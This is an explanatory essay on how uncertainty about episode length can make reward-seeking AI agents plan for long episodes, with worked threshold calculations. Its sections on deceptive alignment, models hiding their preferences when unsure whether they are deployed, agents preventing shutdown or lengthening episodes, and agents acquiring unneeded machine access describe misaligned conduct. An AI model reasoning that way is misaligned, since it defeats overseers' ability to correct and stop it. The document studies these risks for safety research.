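# Why agents unsure how long their episode will last may act as if it will be long

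## Episodes, horizons and expected value

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts one step at a time, and a scoring process produces numbers called rewards. Training makes the agent more likely to act in ways that earn a high total reward over an episode, which is a limited series of steps such as one game of chess or one conversation with a user. An agent often cannot know beforehand how many steps its episode will have. If it tries to maximize its average total reward, it may plan for a long episode even when it is nearly certain of a short one.

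Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, hope that short horizons will keep AI systems honest. They reason that a system with nothing to gain from next month's events has no motive to deceive its overseers today to influence those events. Uncertainty about episode length could weaken this hope, because distant steps can then affect what the system does now.

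Suppose an agent believes its task has a 99% chance of ending after ten steps and a 1% chance of running for ten thousand. At the first step, it must make a permanent choice between two actions. Take pays 10 points immediately and nothing afterwards. Invest pays nothing for the first ten steps, then one point per step until the task ends. Take therefore earns 10 points however long the task runs, while Invest earns nothing if the task ends after ten steps and 9,990 points if it runs for ten thousand. The agent is almost sure that Take will earn more, but the expected value of Invest is 99.9 points, so an agent that maximizes expected value will choose Invest.

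Take or Invest is an artificial example, but AI agents can face similar choices in ordinary work. An agent with a programming job can start on it directly, or it can spend its first hours writing tools that save time overall only if much more work follows. A more worrying possibility is that it spends those hours acquiring access to machines that the job does not yet need.

### The terms and one calculation

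Murphy (2024) defines the standard terms in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from the information it has. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come. A task is episodic if it ends when it reaches a final state, after which a new episode can begin. Murphy notes that an episode's length is generally random; how long a chatbot conversation lasts, for example, depends on the chatbot's replies and the user's reactions. The horizon, written T, is the number of steps left before the episode ends. When T is fixed and the agent knows it, the task is called a finite-horizon problem, and Take or Invest is then trivial.

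The end of an episode is clear in chess but much less clear for an AI system that works for days. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, defines the episode as the period over which training actively pressures the model to optimize. Training corrects the model in response to consequences within that period, but not in response to later ones. The period can be longer than what developers would naturally call an episode, such as a single chat.

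The expected value of an action is the average of its possible totals, with each total weighted by its probability:

$$\mathrm{EV}(a)=\sum_{T}P(T)\,V(a,T)$$

Here P(T) is the probability that the episode lasts T steps, and V(a,T) is the total reward that action a brings in if it does. For Take or Invest the sums are short:

$$\mathrm{EV}(\text{Take})=0.99\times 10+0.01\times 10=10$$

$$\mathrm{EV}(\text{Invest})=0.99\times 0+0.01\times 9{,}990=99.9$$

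Invest comes out almost ten times higher. The word "expected" can mislead here. The expected length of this episode is 109.9 steps, a length that it cannot have, and 99 times in 100 it lasts ten. All of Invest's value comes from the one remaining case. (If that case were improbable enough, below what is known as the threshold probability, Take would win after all.)

Murphy presents the agent's goal as maximizing expected total reward, and treats this as an instance of a general principle of rational choice. This is an idealization, and a trained neural network need not compute expected reward at all. How closely its choices match the ones that calculation would recommend is an empirical question. Saying that an agent "believes" or "wants" something is shorthand for the probabilities and values that would account for its choices.

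Many agents also discount, multiplying each reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. A point n steps away is then worth γⁿ points now. Murphy interprets discounting by γ as assuming that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at the next step. The calculation for Take or Invest above used γ = 1, which counts every step equally. Discounting can reverse its result. With γ = 0.9, Invest is worth about 3.5 points even to an agent that is certain of ten thousand steps, because even the first reward from Invest is multiplied by 0.9 ten times, so the agent picks Take.

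### Why short horizons looked protective

A myopic agent gives no weight to what happens after a short, stated period. In the extreme case, γ is 0 and the agent counts only its next reward. A milder version counts only the rewards from the next k steps. Ordinary discounting comes close to this. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) makes the comparison precise by defining an effective horizon, a number of steps beyond which all remaining rewards together can change the discounted total by no more than a small chosen amount. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, everything more than 459 steps away makes up less than 1% of the largest possible total.

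The case for myopia as a safety measure starts from the delay between deceiving overseers and benefiting from it. A deceptive system behaves as its overseers wish for now so that it can do what it wants later, when they can no longer stop it. A system with a short horizon would have no reason to wait. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes a long horizon in its definition of deceptive alignment, the risk that most concerns the company's safety researchers. Under that definition, an AI system pursues a long-horizon goal that its developers do not want, knows that they do not want it, and deliberately disempowers people to achieve it.

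*Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay from an online forum on AI safety, illustrates myopia with a button. An agent that presses the button gets 1 point in this episode and loses 10 in the next. An agent that doesn't press it gives up reward now for more later, as a deceptive agent does. A myopic agent always presses the button, and the essay's aim is to find agents that reliably do so.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a training method. They reward each action on its own, and a human or automated overseer supplies the foresight by scoring how useful the action looks for the future. They prove that this gives an agent an incentive to influence its present state and reward but not later ones, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives it an incentive to influence them all. An agent trained this way might know of a trick that would raise its reward five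 steps later and still have no incentive to set it up.

The guarantee covers only incentives that come from training. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model may pursue multi-step schemes for reasons that did not come from its reinforcement learning. *Open Problems with Myopia* makes a related distinction between myopic training and myopic cognition. Training that looks only at the short term may produce an agent that thinks only about the short term, but it does not have to.

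A looser form of the hope relies on short episodes instead of strict myopia. Carlsmith argues that if any takeover would need at least six months, an AI that wants only reward on its current episode has no reason to work towards one when the episode is shorter than that. It might even report other AIs that were planning a takeover, if it were rewarded for doing so. Rohin Shah, who leads work on alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, gave a current version of this argument in an 80,000 Hours interview published in June 2026. Shah said developers might run reinforcement learning over a week or a month at most, so the default prediction is a system that grabs reward within that span. He said a system that aimed for something as large as world takeover would need much longer horizons. He did not rule out that habits of deception learned on short tasks would carry over to long ones.

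Carlsmith adds that this is less reassuring as episodes get longer, and developers have reasons to lengthen them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that existing evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access until it had built new evaluations and closer monitoring. OpenAI's explanation was that persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

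The looser hope also depends on the AI's estimate of its episode's length matching the developers'. Strict myopia doesn't, because an agent that counts only the next ten steps does so however many follow. But an agent that counts its whole episode has to estimate how long the episode is.

### Three agents that are easy to confuse

A myopic agent gives weight only to the next k steps. A horizon-uncertain agent gives weight to every step of its episode but doesn't know how many there will be. An agent with a beyond-episode goal also gives weight to what happens after the episode ends. In Carlsmith's example of how such a goal could arise, developers train a model to collect as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes. The model could instead learn the goal of maximizing gold coins over all time, and training might never correct this, since both goals can earn the same reward within the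 ten minutes.

Varying the probability of the long episode in Take or Invest separates the three agents if the myopic agent counts only ten steps and the investment keeps producing for thousands of steps after the episode ends. Only the agent with the beyond-episode goal cares about that later output.

| Agent | Long episode impossible | Long episode has a 1% chance | Long episode certain |
|---|---|---|---|
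| Myopic agent | Take | Take | Take |
| Horizon-uncertain agent | Take | Invest | Invest |
| Agent with a beyond-episode goal | Invest | Invest | Invest |

The argument about long episodes concerns the horizon-uncertain agent, the only one whose choice changes with the odds. This agent cares about nothing after its episode. In AI safety, the usual candidate is the on-episode reward-seeker, an AI that ultimately wants reward on its current episode. Redwood Research's essay *Fitness-Seekers* treats how long such an AI expects its episode to last as a key question for takeover risk. An AI that expects its reward after one small task has little time to seize control. If it regards its whole deployment as one long episode, seizing control becomes a much more plausible way to get a high score.

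These agents are harder to tell apart in practice than in the table. A system with a beyond-episode goal may choose Take because it knows that its overseers reward Take and it wants to keep their trust. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) calls a policy reward-seeking to the extent that it represents the grader or the oversight process and its beliefs about that process guide its behaviour. The definition deliberately leaves open whether the system wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, since under oversight both kinds adapt to what they think will earn reward.

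Redwood Research describes a "return-on-the-action seeker", which is similar to the myopic agent but less short-sighted. It cares only about the score that training gives its current action, but that score normally includes later rewards. In the standard set-up for language models, a single reward arrives at the end of the episode, and every action gets the same score as the whole episode. The agent then behaves exactly like an on-episode reward-seeker, and uncertainty about the episode's length affects it in the same way.

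### Believing and acting as if

The agent that chooses Invest correctly believes that its task will almost certainly last ten steps. It still acts as if the episode will be long because its choice makes a difference of only 10 points if the episode is short, but 9,980 points if it is long.

A variant of the button in *Open Problems with Myopia* has the same structure, though its agent is myopic and is unsure which time step it is at rather than how long its episode will last. Pressing still earns 1 point, but it now takes 10 points from every agent at a time step later than 1,000. The agent stops pressing once it gives more than a 10% probability to being past step 1,000, because a 10% chance of losing 10 points cancels the sure gain of 1. An agent that is 85% confident of being early therefore acts as it would if it knew it was late.

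For an agent that wants only reward, any chance of being in training, however small, can be enough to determine what it does. Redwood Research thinks it quite plausible that a reward-seeking AI in real use, where nobody is scoring it, would act as though it were still in training by conditioning on the possibility that it is. This means reasoning as if it were in training and setting the alternatives aside. The agent loses nothing by doing this, because its choice can't affect its reward when nobody is scoring it. The agent in Take or Invest, by contrast, has 10 points to lose if the episode is short, so its choice still depends on how likely that is.

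An operator who truthfully tells the agent that its task will almost certainly be short gives it no new information. The agent will change its choice only if the message lowers its estimate of the chance of a long episode far enough. An observer can also infer only a limited amount from the agent's choice, since an agent that picks Invest may be convinced that thousands of steps lie ahead or may think the chance of that is one in a hundred.

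## How a small chance of a long episode can decide an action

The smallest chance of a long episode that can change an agent's choice depends on how much the agent loses by preparing if the episode turns out to be short, and how much it gains by preparing if the episode is long. Both amounts are easier to calculate if Invest pays steadily, so from here on it pays 0.1 point at every step, starting with the first. Take still pays 10 points at once and nothing later, and the agent still makes one permanent choice at the first step.

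| Episode length | Take | Invest | Invest minus Take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 10 | 1 | −9 |
| 100 steps | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1,000 steps | 10 | 100 | +90 |
| 10,000 steps | 10 | 1,000 | +990 |

### From stakes to a threshold

The last column of the table shows the stakes, written D(T): the value of Invest minus the value of Take in an episode of T steps. Subtracting one expected value from the other gives

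$$\mathrm{EV}(\text{Invest})-\mathrm{EV}(\text{Take})=\sum_{T}P(T)\,D(T)$$

An agent that maximizes expected value chooses Invest if this sum is positive. Each possible length therefore affects the choice in proportion to its probability times its stakes, which is called stakes-weighting. A length that is a hundred times less likely than another still has more influence if its stakes are more than a hundred times larger.

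Suppose now that only two lengths are possible, a short one and a long one, and that the agent gives the long one probability p. Call the points that Invest gives up in the short episode the loss, and the extra points it earns in the long episode the gain. Invest has the higher expected value if p × gain is greater than (1 − p) × loss, which rearranges to

$$p>\frac{\text{loss}}{\text{loss}+\text{gain}}$$

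The right-hand side is the threshold probability. If the episode lasts either 10 or 1,000 steps, the threshold is 9/(9 + 90), or about 9.1%. If the long episode would last 10,000 steps instead, the threshold is 9/(9 + 990), or about 0.9%.

A 2% chance of a long episode falls between these two thresholds. If "long" means 1,000 steps, the agent chooses Take, because Invest has an expected gain of 1.8 points (2% of 90) and an expected loss of 8.8 (98% of 9). If "long" means 10,000 steps, the expected gain rises to 19.8 points and the agent chooses Invest, although it is still 98% confident that the episode will be short.

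The formula also gives the 10% threshold for the button in *Open Problems with Myopia*, where the loss is 1 point and the net gain is 9.

Doctors use this calculation too. *The threshold model revisited* describes a model by Pauker and Kassirer for deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. Treatment does some harm to a healthy patient and some good to a sick one, so the doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above the point at which treating and not treating have the same expected utility. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* writes that point as 1/(1 + benefit/harm), which is the formula above in another form. It can therefore be reasonable to treat a patient who is probably healthy, if the treatment is mild and the disease is deadly. An agent that prepares for a long episode it doesn't expect is reasoning in the same way.

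The threshold keeps falling as the long episode gets longer. A one-in-a-million chance justifies Invest if the long episode would last a little over 90 million steps. If the gain can grow without limit, no probability above zero is too small, which is why critics call the argument fanatical.

Only differences between the actions' values enter the formula. Suppose the agent also receives 5 points at every step, whatever it chose at the start. A 10,000-step episode is then worth more than 50,000 points and a ten-step episode no more than 60, but the threshold is still 0.9%, because the extra points cancel when one action's value is subtracted from the other's. *Characterizing Decision-Analysis Performances of Risk Prediction Models Using ADAPT Curves* makes the equivalent point about medical predictions. A prediction can be right or wrong about a sick patient or a healthy one, but the utilities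 of these four outcomes affect the decision only through a single threshold built from two differences between them. The large reward available in a long episode therefore affects the agent's decision only if the present choice changes how much of it the agent gets.

### When only the expected length matters

Because Invest pays the same amount at every step, its expected value is 0.1 times the expected length of the episode. It beats Take whenever the expected length is more than 100 steps. With a 2% chance of 1,000 steps the expected length is 29.8, and with a 2% chance of 10,000 it is 209.8. An agent that knew its episode would last exactly 210 steps would also choose Invest, though it would have no doubt about the length at all. (If many lengths are possible, a few very long and very unlikely ones can dominate the average.)

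The same result follows from adding up the reward step by step. Mandal, Radanović and colleagues (2023), in *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths*, start from the fact that the agent collects the reward at step h only if the episode lasts at least that long:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{total reward}]=\sum_{h=1}^{\infty}P(T\ge h)\,\mathbb{E}[r_h]$$

Here r_h is the reward that the agent's policy would earn at step h if the episode were still running. So uncertainty about length works like discounting, with each step's reward weighted by the probability of reaching that step. For the agent with a 2% chance of 10,000 steps, rewards from the first ten steps count in full and rewards from the next 9,990 count at 2%. Invest is worth 0.1 × (10 + 199.8), or 20.98 points, as before.

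This form also shows why a mixture of a short and a long episode differs so much from a steady risk of ending. If the episode has a 10% chance of ending after every step, the weight shrinks by a tenth with each step, and the thousandth step has a weight of less than one in 10⁴⁵. In the mixture, the weight drops once, from 1 to 0.02 after step ten, and stays there until step 10,000. An agent still running after step ten knows that it is in the long episode.

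Mandal and colleagues warn against planning as if the episode will last exactly its expected length, which fails when very long episodes are common enough. It can fail even with only two possible lengths. Suppose a variant of Invest yields nothing until step 501 and 0.1 point per step after that. An agent that plans for exactly 210 steps will see no benefit in it. But in the 2% of cases where the episode lasts 10,000 steps, the investment yields 950 points, so its expected value is 19 points, still more than Take's. The expected length is enough to choose between two actions only when the difference between their values changes by the same amount with every extra step.

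### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that the agent values its whole episode, that its present action changes the value it gets later, that value adds up over steps, that the best action for a short episode differs from the best one for a long episode, and that the agent loses value by waiting to find out the length. Take or Invest satisfies all five assumptions, and small changes to it show what happens when one fails.

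An agent that counts only its next 50 steps values Invest at 5 points at most, so it will choose Take even if it is certain the episode will last 10,000 steps. Any agent that counts fewer than 100 steps will do the same. Steep discounting can also rule out Invest. With a discount factor of 0.99, an investment that pays forever is worth exactly 10 points, the same as Take, so an agent that discounts more steeply never invests. Under milder discounting, a small chance of a long episode can still decide the action. With a factor of 0.999, Invest is worth about 100 points in a 10,000-step episode instead of 1,000, and the threshold rises from 0.9% to about 9%.

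In many tasks, an agent cannot affect later rewards. For example, an agent might label one photograph per step and receive a separate score for each label. Labeling the current photograph carefully is worth the same whether ten more follow or ten thousand, so D(T) is the same for every length and the probabilities of different lengths don't affect the agent's choice. Even if the agent is very unsure how long the episode will last and cares a great deal about all of it, it has no reason to act differently. This changes if it can do something now that helps with later photographs, such as writing a program to label them.

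Whether value adds up over an episode depends on how overseers score the agent. If they used its average reward per step instead of the total, Invest would score 0.1 in an episode of any length. Take would score 1 over ten steps and 0.001 over 10,000. Investing would therefore lose 0.9 in the short episode and gain 0.099 in the long one, so the agent would invest only if it thought the chance of a long episode was above about 90%. Its developers would probably expect much the same behavior. Making the long episode even longer would hardly lower this threshold, because the gain can never exceed 0.1.

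An agent's utility may also grow less than proportionally with its total reward. *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning* (2012) considers planners that maximize expected utility, where utility can be any function of total reward. The threshold formula still works for them if utilities replace points. If utility is the square root of the total, the two thresholds rise from 9.1% and 0.9% to about 24% and 7%, so the agent that gives the long episode a 2% chance chooses Take in both cases. Expected length alone no longer predicts its choice. The long episode still counts for more as it gets longer, but this effect would eventually stop growing if utility had a ceiling.

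The argument is also not needed to explain an agent's choice if the same action is best at every length. If Invest earned 2 points per step, it would earn 20 points in a ten-step episode, and even an agent certain of ten steps would choose it. Similarly, an agent with a programming job will probably read the instructions first whether it expects an hour's work or a month's, so an observer can't tell from this which one it is preparing for.

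A result known as the turnpike theorem identifies a large class of such cases. For problems with discounting, *Turnpikes and Random Walk* (2021) shows that there is some number of steps beyond which extra length stops affecting the best early actions. If that number is 100, an agent with 1,000 steps left and an agent with 10,000 left should choose their next action from the same set, and this holds until only 100 steps remain. The paper also proves a version without discounting. Take or Invest has a simple turnpike at 100 steps, since Invest is best in every longer episode. An agent unsure whether its episode will last 1,000 or 10,000 steps can therefore ignore the difference. Its uncertainty matters only if it also gives some probability to lengths below 100.

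The assumption that the agent loses by waiting may be the easiest to overlook and the easiest for a task to violate. If the agent can take the 10 points and still start the investment later, it should take the points at once and see whether an eleventh step arrives. If one does, the agent knows that the episode will last 10,000 steps and starts the investment with 9,990 of them left. It gets 10 points in the short episode and 1,009 in the long one, which in both cases is more than it would get by investing from the start. For the first ten steps, it behaves like an agent that has never considered a long episode.

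Suppose instead that starting late carries a penalty. An agent that gives the long episode a 2% chance should still wait unless the penalty is more than 450 points, nearly half of what a late investment would earn. So a remote chance of a long episode justifies early preparation only if preparing later would be impossible or carry a large penalty. An agent with a programming job can usually write its tools when the extra work arrives. The argument for preparing early is stronger when the agent has an opportunity to obtain access to more machines, because that opportunity might not come again.

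### A longer horizon can make an agent cautious

The formula doesn't determine which of two actions is the far-sighted one, and sometimes it is the timid one. Discussions of long horizons in AI safety tend to focus on ambition, such as an AI that seeks power because it expects to have time to use it. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) analyse agents that must stop when a budget runs out. When the budget is low, such an agent takes risks if few steps remain and avoids them if many do.

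Their main example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. If the budget reaches zero, the user leaves. In each round the assistant can give one of three replies:

| Reply | Possible effects on satisfaction | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 always | 1 |
| Moderate answer | +10 (90%), −20 (10%) | 7 |
| Very detailed answer | +10 (95%), −100 (5%) | 4.5 |

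The moderate answer has the best average. But suppose one round is left and satisfaction stands at 10. The assistant can't lose more than those 10 points, because the user will leave. That makes the very detailed answer worth 9 points to the assistant and the moderate answer 8, so it gives the very detailed answer and ignores how bad the worst outcome would be for the user.

When many rounds remain, losing the user means losing all of them, so an assistant with a low budget asks for more detail, builds up trust slowly, and moves to the moderate answer once satisfaction is high enough. Jarne Ornia and colleagues report that the assistant stops choosing the risky answer at a horizon somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds. A rough calculation shows why. If each future round is worth about 7 points, a 5% risk of losing the user means an expected loss of about 35 points with 100 rounds left and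 about 70 with 200 left. Building up trust first sacrifices about the same number of points in both cases.

The assistant knows its maximum horizon, so this example shows the effect of a longer horizon, not of uncertainty about it. A coin game from the same paper can show both. A player starts with $1 and chooses between two coins each round. The silver coin always pays $1. The gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability, and a player who runs out of money is out of the game. With three rounds to play, a player who starts with gold ends with $6.88 on average, compared with $6.50 for one who starts with silver. With ten rounds, the same calculation gives $10 for gold and $11 for silver.

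Now suppose the player does not know how many rounds there will be, but will find out right after the first flip. Choosing silver loses about 38 cents if the game has three rounds and gains $1 if it has ten, so silver is the better choice when the chance of ten rounds is above about 27%. If the long game has 100 rounds, choosing silver gains $46 in it, and the threshold falls to 0.8%. A player who is 99% sure of a short game should then still choose silver, even though gambling is best in a short game. As in Take or Invest, an unlikely long episode decides the action, but here it makes the player more careful.

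Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tried the game on five language models, as an illustration, not a statistical test. Given as much time as they needed, three reasoning models from the first half of 2025 (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold for three rounds and silver for ten. When the prompt told them to answer quickly, they chose silver for three rounds as well. Two models without extended reasoning always chose silver. These answers fit the theory, but Gemini 2.5 Pro used a different calculation for each game. It counted a losing flip as costing only the money the player had in the three-round game, but the full $10 in the ten-round game. The second method would have favored silver in the three-round game too, so the model's switch to silver is not good evidence that it was responding to the horizon.

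### Preparing for a long episode and making it longer

The assistant's caution differs from the agent's choice of Invest in one important way. By keeping the user happy, the assistant makes the conversation last longer. Invest only prepares for a long episode and has no effect on whether one happens. The derivation assumed as much, because it used the same probabilities P(T) for both actions. If an action can change the length of the episode, each action needs its own probabilities:

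$$\mathrm{EV}(a)=\sum_{T}P(T\mid a)\,V(a,T)$$

Mandal and colleagues make a similar distinction between tasks in which nature draws the length of the episode and tasks in which the learner largely controls it, as when a robot's episode ends once it finishes a job. Their method of treating uncertainty as a discount works only when nature draws the length. If different policies lead to different lengths, no single set of discounts applies to all of them.

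An agent can have a reason to lengthen its episode without being uncertain about anything. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a small grid on which an agent collects coins. The game lasts two steps, but the agent can add three more by moving onto a button. Agents trained by standard reinforcement learning often learn to go to the button first, because the extra steps let them collect more coins. Such an agent knows that the button extends the game from two steps to five, and it prefers the longer game.

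The reward that cancelled out of the earlier calculation matters when the agent can affect how long its episode lasts. Suppose an agent in Take or Invest has made its choice and can then shift one percentage point of probability from a ten-step episode to a 10,000-step one. This is worth nothing if it chose Take, because it has already received its 10 points, and about 10 points if it chose Invest. But if the agent also receives 5 points at every step regardless of its choice, the same shift is worth about 500 points after Take and 510 after Invest. Those 5 points per step had no effect on whether it should prepare for a long episode, but they give it a strong reason to bring one about. An agent that earns a steady reward for carrying on may therefore have a strong reason to avoid being stopped even if it has little reason to prepare for a long episode.

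The two incentives also call for different safeguards. A timer that the agent cannot influence removes any benefit from trying to lengthen the episode, but an agent that doesn't know when the timer will go off still has the same reason to prepare for a long one. Telling the agent the exact length removes that uncertainty, but if the agent can influence the timer, it may also help the agent work out when to interfere.

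Thorstad discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that describes the incentive to lengthen an episode in general terms. An agent has a button that shuts it down if somebody presses it. The agent can leave the button alone or make a press more or less likely. Under six assumptions about its preferences and planning, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running to what it expects if it is shut down will reliably act to prevent the press. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself.

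Thorstad accepts the theorem but doubts it shows much about catastrophes. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could end badly, and an agent that cares about what people want may also be reluctant to defy the people who made it. Thorstad adds that a preference for longer episodes is often good, since an agent can use the extra time to do useful work.

The reply is reasonable for an agent that cares about human preferences, or about the harm that a request to stop might signal. An on-episode reward-seeker cares about these only where its reward depends on them. It will treat the request as information about its future reward, and will comply if it expects to lose more reward by defying the request than it would gain from the remaining steps.

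## Why an AI agent might not know how long its episode is

In Take or Invest, the agent starts with the exact probability of each episode length. A real AI system would have to estimate these probabilities, and three kinds of uncertainty can affect the estimates.

| Uncertainty about | What the agent doesn't know | What the argument needs in order to apply |
|---|---|---|
| Length | How many steps are left | Nothing further |
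| Position | Which step it has reached, or whether it is in training or in deployment (real use) | A rule for giving probabilities to positions |
| Scope | Which later rewards count as its own | A fact that settles the answer |

The calculation so far used only the probabilities of different lengths, so it covers only uncertainty about length. It extends fairly easily to uncertainty about position. It extends to uncertainty about scope only in some cases, because an agent can be unsure what it wants as well as what will happen.

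### How large an episode a model takes itself to be in

*Fitness-Seekers*, which Alex Mallen wrote for Redwood Research in January 2026, defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward. These sets need not match the conversation, which someone watching a chatbot would probably call the episode, or any other boundary that the model can see. If developers train a model to check its own work and score the checking separately, a single transcript contains two episodes. If they give one score to a project that took fifty transcripts, all fifty belong to the same episode.

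A model can read its transcript, but the transcript doesn't show how developers will group its actions when they calculate rewards. The model has to guess from its past training and its current task. One clue is the size of the task. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) contrasts an AI told to advance the frontier of AI capabilities with one told to improve a single part of the training process on a small budget. The paper predicts more dangerous behavior from the first, because a larger task suggests a larger episode.

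Seizing control would take many actions, most of which earn no reward by themselves. For example, an AI might copy a password on Monday that is useful only on Friday. Copying it is a risk with no benefit if the episode ends and is rewarded on Monday evening. But if the whole deployment is one episode, the AI has a reason to copy the password and use it later, because both actions contribute to the same reward. Short episodes don't completely remove the danger, because AIs in different episodes might collude, which Redwood Research regards as a serious concern.

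Even a small probability that its deployment is one episode can affect a model's choice. Suppose a model in Take or Invest assigns a 99.99% probability to its episode being a ten-step job and 0.01% to its being a million-step deployment. The model should choose Invest, because 0.01% is above the threshold probability for a million steps, which is about 0.009%.

An agent may not learn much about the length of its episode by waiting. It can see whether its task continues for another step. But developers don't normally show a language model its reward while it works, so when a second job follows the first, the model can't tell whether the first episode has ended. It could remain unsure for its whole deployment.

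### Steps, tokens and days

Even a model that knows where its episode ends may measure the episode's length differently from its developers. Carlsmith points out that a model may measure time in steps or in tokens, the fragments of words that it reads and writes, rather than in hours or days. An episode of 10,000 steps takes less than three hours at one step per second, but about 27 years at one step per day, perhaps because the agent must wait for the result of an experiment at each step.

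A model that cares about its next 10,000 steps could have a horizon of an afternoon in one job and several years in another, without any change in its values. This complicates the hope that short episodes will be protective, which Shah and Carlsmith both stated in terms of weeks or months.

Redwood Research expects many reward-seeking AIs to be short-sighted in calendar time as well, because events years later never affected their scores in training. This is reasonable if training teaches a model to care about calendar time, but the same experience could teach it to care about the number of steps. If every training episode has about as many steps as seconds, training can't distinguish between the two.

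### An agent that has lost its place

An agent that loses track of its position in an episode often can't tell how many steps are left, even if it knows the episode's total length. Suppose every episode lasts exactly 1,000 steps, and the agent may be offered the choice between Take and Invest at any of them. If it has lost count and considers every step equally likely, it expects about 500 more, values Invest at about 50 points and chooses it. Even an agent that is 85% sure it has reached the last fifty steps should choose Invest, which is worth 10.05 points to it, compared with 10 for Take. AI agents on long jobs can lose track of their position when the software that runs them deletes or condenses the early part of their record.

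The button example in *Open Problems with Myopia* shows that uncertainty about the current time step can also affect a myopic agent. In the variant described earlier, each time step has a different agent that cares only about its own reward. An agent refrains from pressing the button once it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past step 1,000.

An agent that is early but doesn't know it may therefore give up a point, which spares the late agents a loss of 10, even though it doesn't care about them. If developers make an agent indifferent to the future, it won't necessarily act that way unless it also knows whether it is early or late.

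The 10% threshold includes only the harm from the agent's own press. If all the agents reason alike, each might suppose that the others will do whatever it does. A late agent would then lose 10 points for each of a thousand early agents that pressed, and the threshold would fall to about 0.01%. *Open Problems with Myopia* discusses this kind of reasoning, which it calls superrationality. In the original version of the button, a press takes 10 points from the next agent only. An agent would still do better if neither it nor its predecessor pressed, because it would give up 1 point and avoid losing 10. The two can't negotiate this across time, but similar agents might reach the same result by expecting each other to reason the same way.

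Whether an agent reasons like this depends on its decision theory, the rule it uses to connect its choices to outcomes. An agent that considers only what its own press will cause keeps the 10% threshold. In a post from March 2026, Redwood Research argues that AIs seeking reward on the current episode will probably consider only what their actions cause, because most reinforcement learning methods select for actions that cause high reward. If that is right, the higher threshold of 10% applies to them.

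*Open Problems with Myopia* has a second example, in which the agents don't know whose reward they are affecting. Alice and Bob each choose whether to cooperate. If both do, each gets 1 point, and if neither does, each loses 1. If only one cooperates, the cooperator loses 1 point and the other gets 2. Neither has a selfish reason to cooperate. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the game will swap their actions, so that Alice receives the reward for what Bob tried to do and Bob receives the reward for what Alice tried to do. When only one of them cooperates, each can expect half a point, the average of 2 and −1. Alice now does better by cooperating whatever Bob does, because she gets 1 point instead of 0.5 if he cooperates, and 0.5 instead of −1 if he doesn't. She still cares only about herself, but if she defects, Bob may be the one who benefits.

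### Training or deployment

An AI system's most important question about its position is probably whether it is in training or in deployment. The essay concludes that a model unsure of this might be deceptive because the expected gain is greater than the expected loss. Suppose a model is 95% sure that it is in training, where it loses 1 point of reward by hiding its real preferences. If hiding them would gain it 100 points in deployment, the 5% chance of being there is worth 5 points, which is more than it would lose, so the model should hide them.

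The same calculation can also make a model behave well. Suppose a deployed model could gain 1 point by breaking a rule, but would lose 10 to an overseer if it were actually in training. Obeying the rule then gives it a higher expected score if its chance of being in training is more than about 9%. (The button's threshold is 10% because a late agent still collects its point for pressing.) So uncertainty about whether it is in training or deployment can make a model more or less safe. A model that can't tell which it is in will tend to act in both as if it were in the one with the higher stakes.

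An AI that wants only reward loses nothing by acting as if it is in training. But real models are likely to have a mixture of motives, and *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes two ways a reward-seeking motive could combine with the others. A conditioning model does what would be best if it were in training, however strong the evidence that it isn't. It tries to imagine the most likely way it could still be in training. A non-conditioning model weights its desire for reward by the probability that it is in training, so its other motives have more influence when it thinks it is in deployment and that nobody will modify it.

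Suppose that leaving a certain file alone is worth 1 point to a model if it is in training, and that satisfying its curiosity by looking inside is worth 0.05 points if it is not. The non-conditioning model uses the threshold formula, so it opens the file once its probability of being in training falls below about 4.8%. The conditioning model leaves the file alone whatever the odds, because it rules out the possibility that it is not in training before calculating anything.

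Redwood Research gives a reason to expect training to favor conditioning. A non-conditioning model will sometimes mistake training for deployment, make less effort and score badly, while a conditioning model will keep earning reward. But this pressure may be weak. If nothing in training looks as real as actual deployment, then training never penalizes a model for what it does when it is as sure of being deployed as it would be in actual deployment. A model could learn to try hard when it is 60% sure it is in deployment and still make less effort when it is 99.9% sure.

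A conditioning model can still be unsure how long its episode is. It uses the probability of each length given that it is in training, written P(T | training). A non-conditioning model would also consider how likely training is. Suppose the conditioning model assigns a 1% probability to being in training and, given training, 99% to an episode of ten steps and 1% to one of 10,000. The probability that it is in a long training episode is then 0.01%. But it conditions on training, so it uses 1%. It therefore calculates an expected length of 109.9 steps, values Invest at 10.99 points and chooses it.

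If every training episode had lasted ten steps, the same model might choose Take even several months into a deployment, as long as it still expected a ten-step episode. It may stop expecting one, because it looks for the most likely way that its situation could be training, and after several months on one project, that may be a very long training episode. Short training episodes therefore limit how long the model expects its episode to be only while its situation resembles them.

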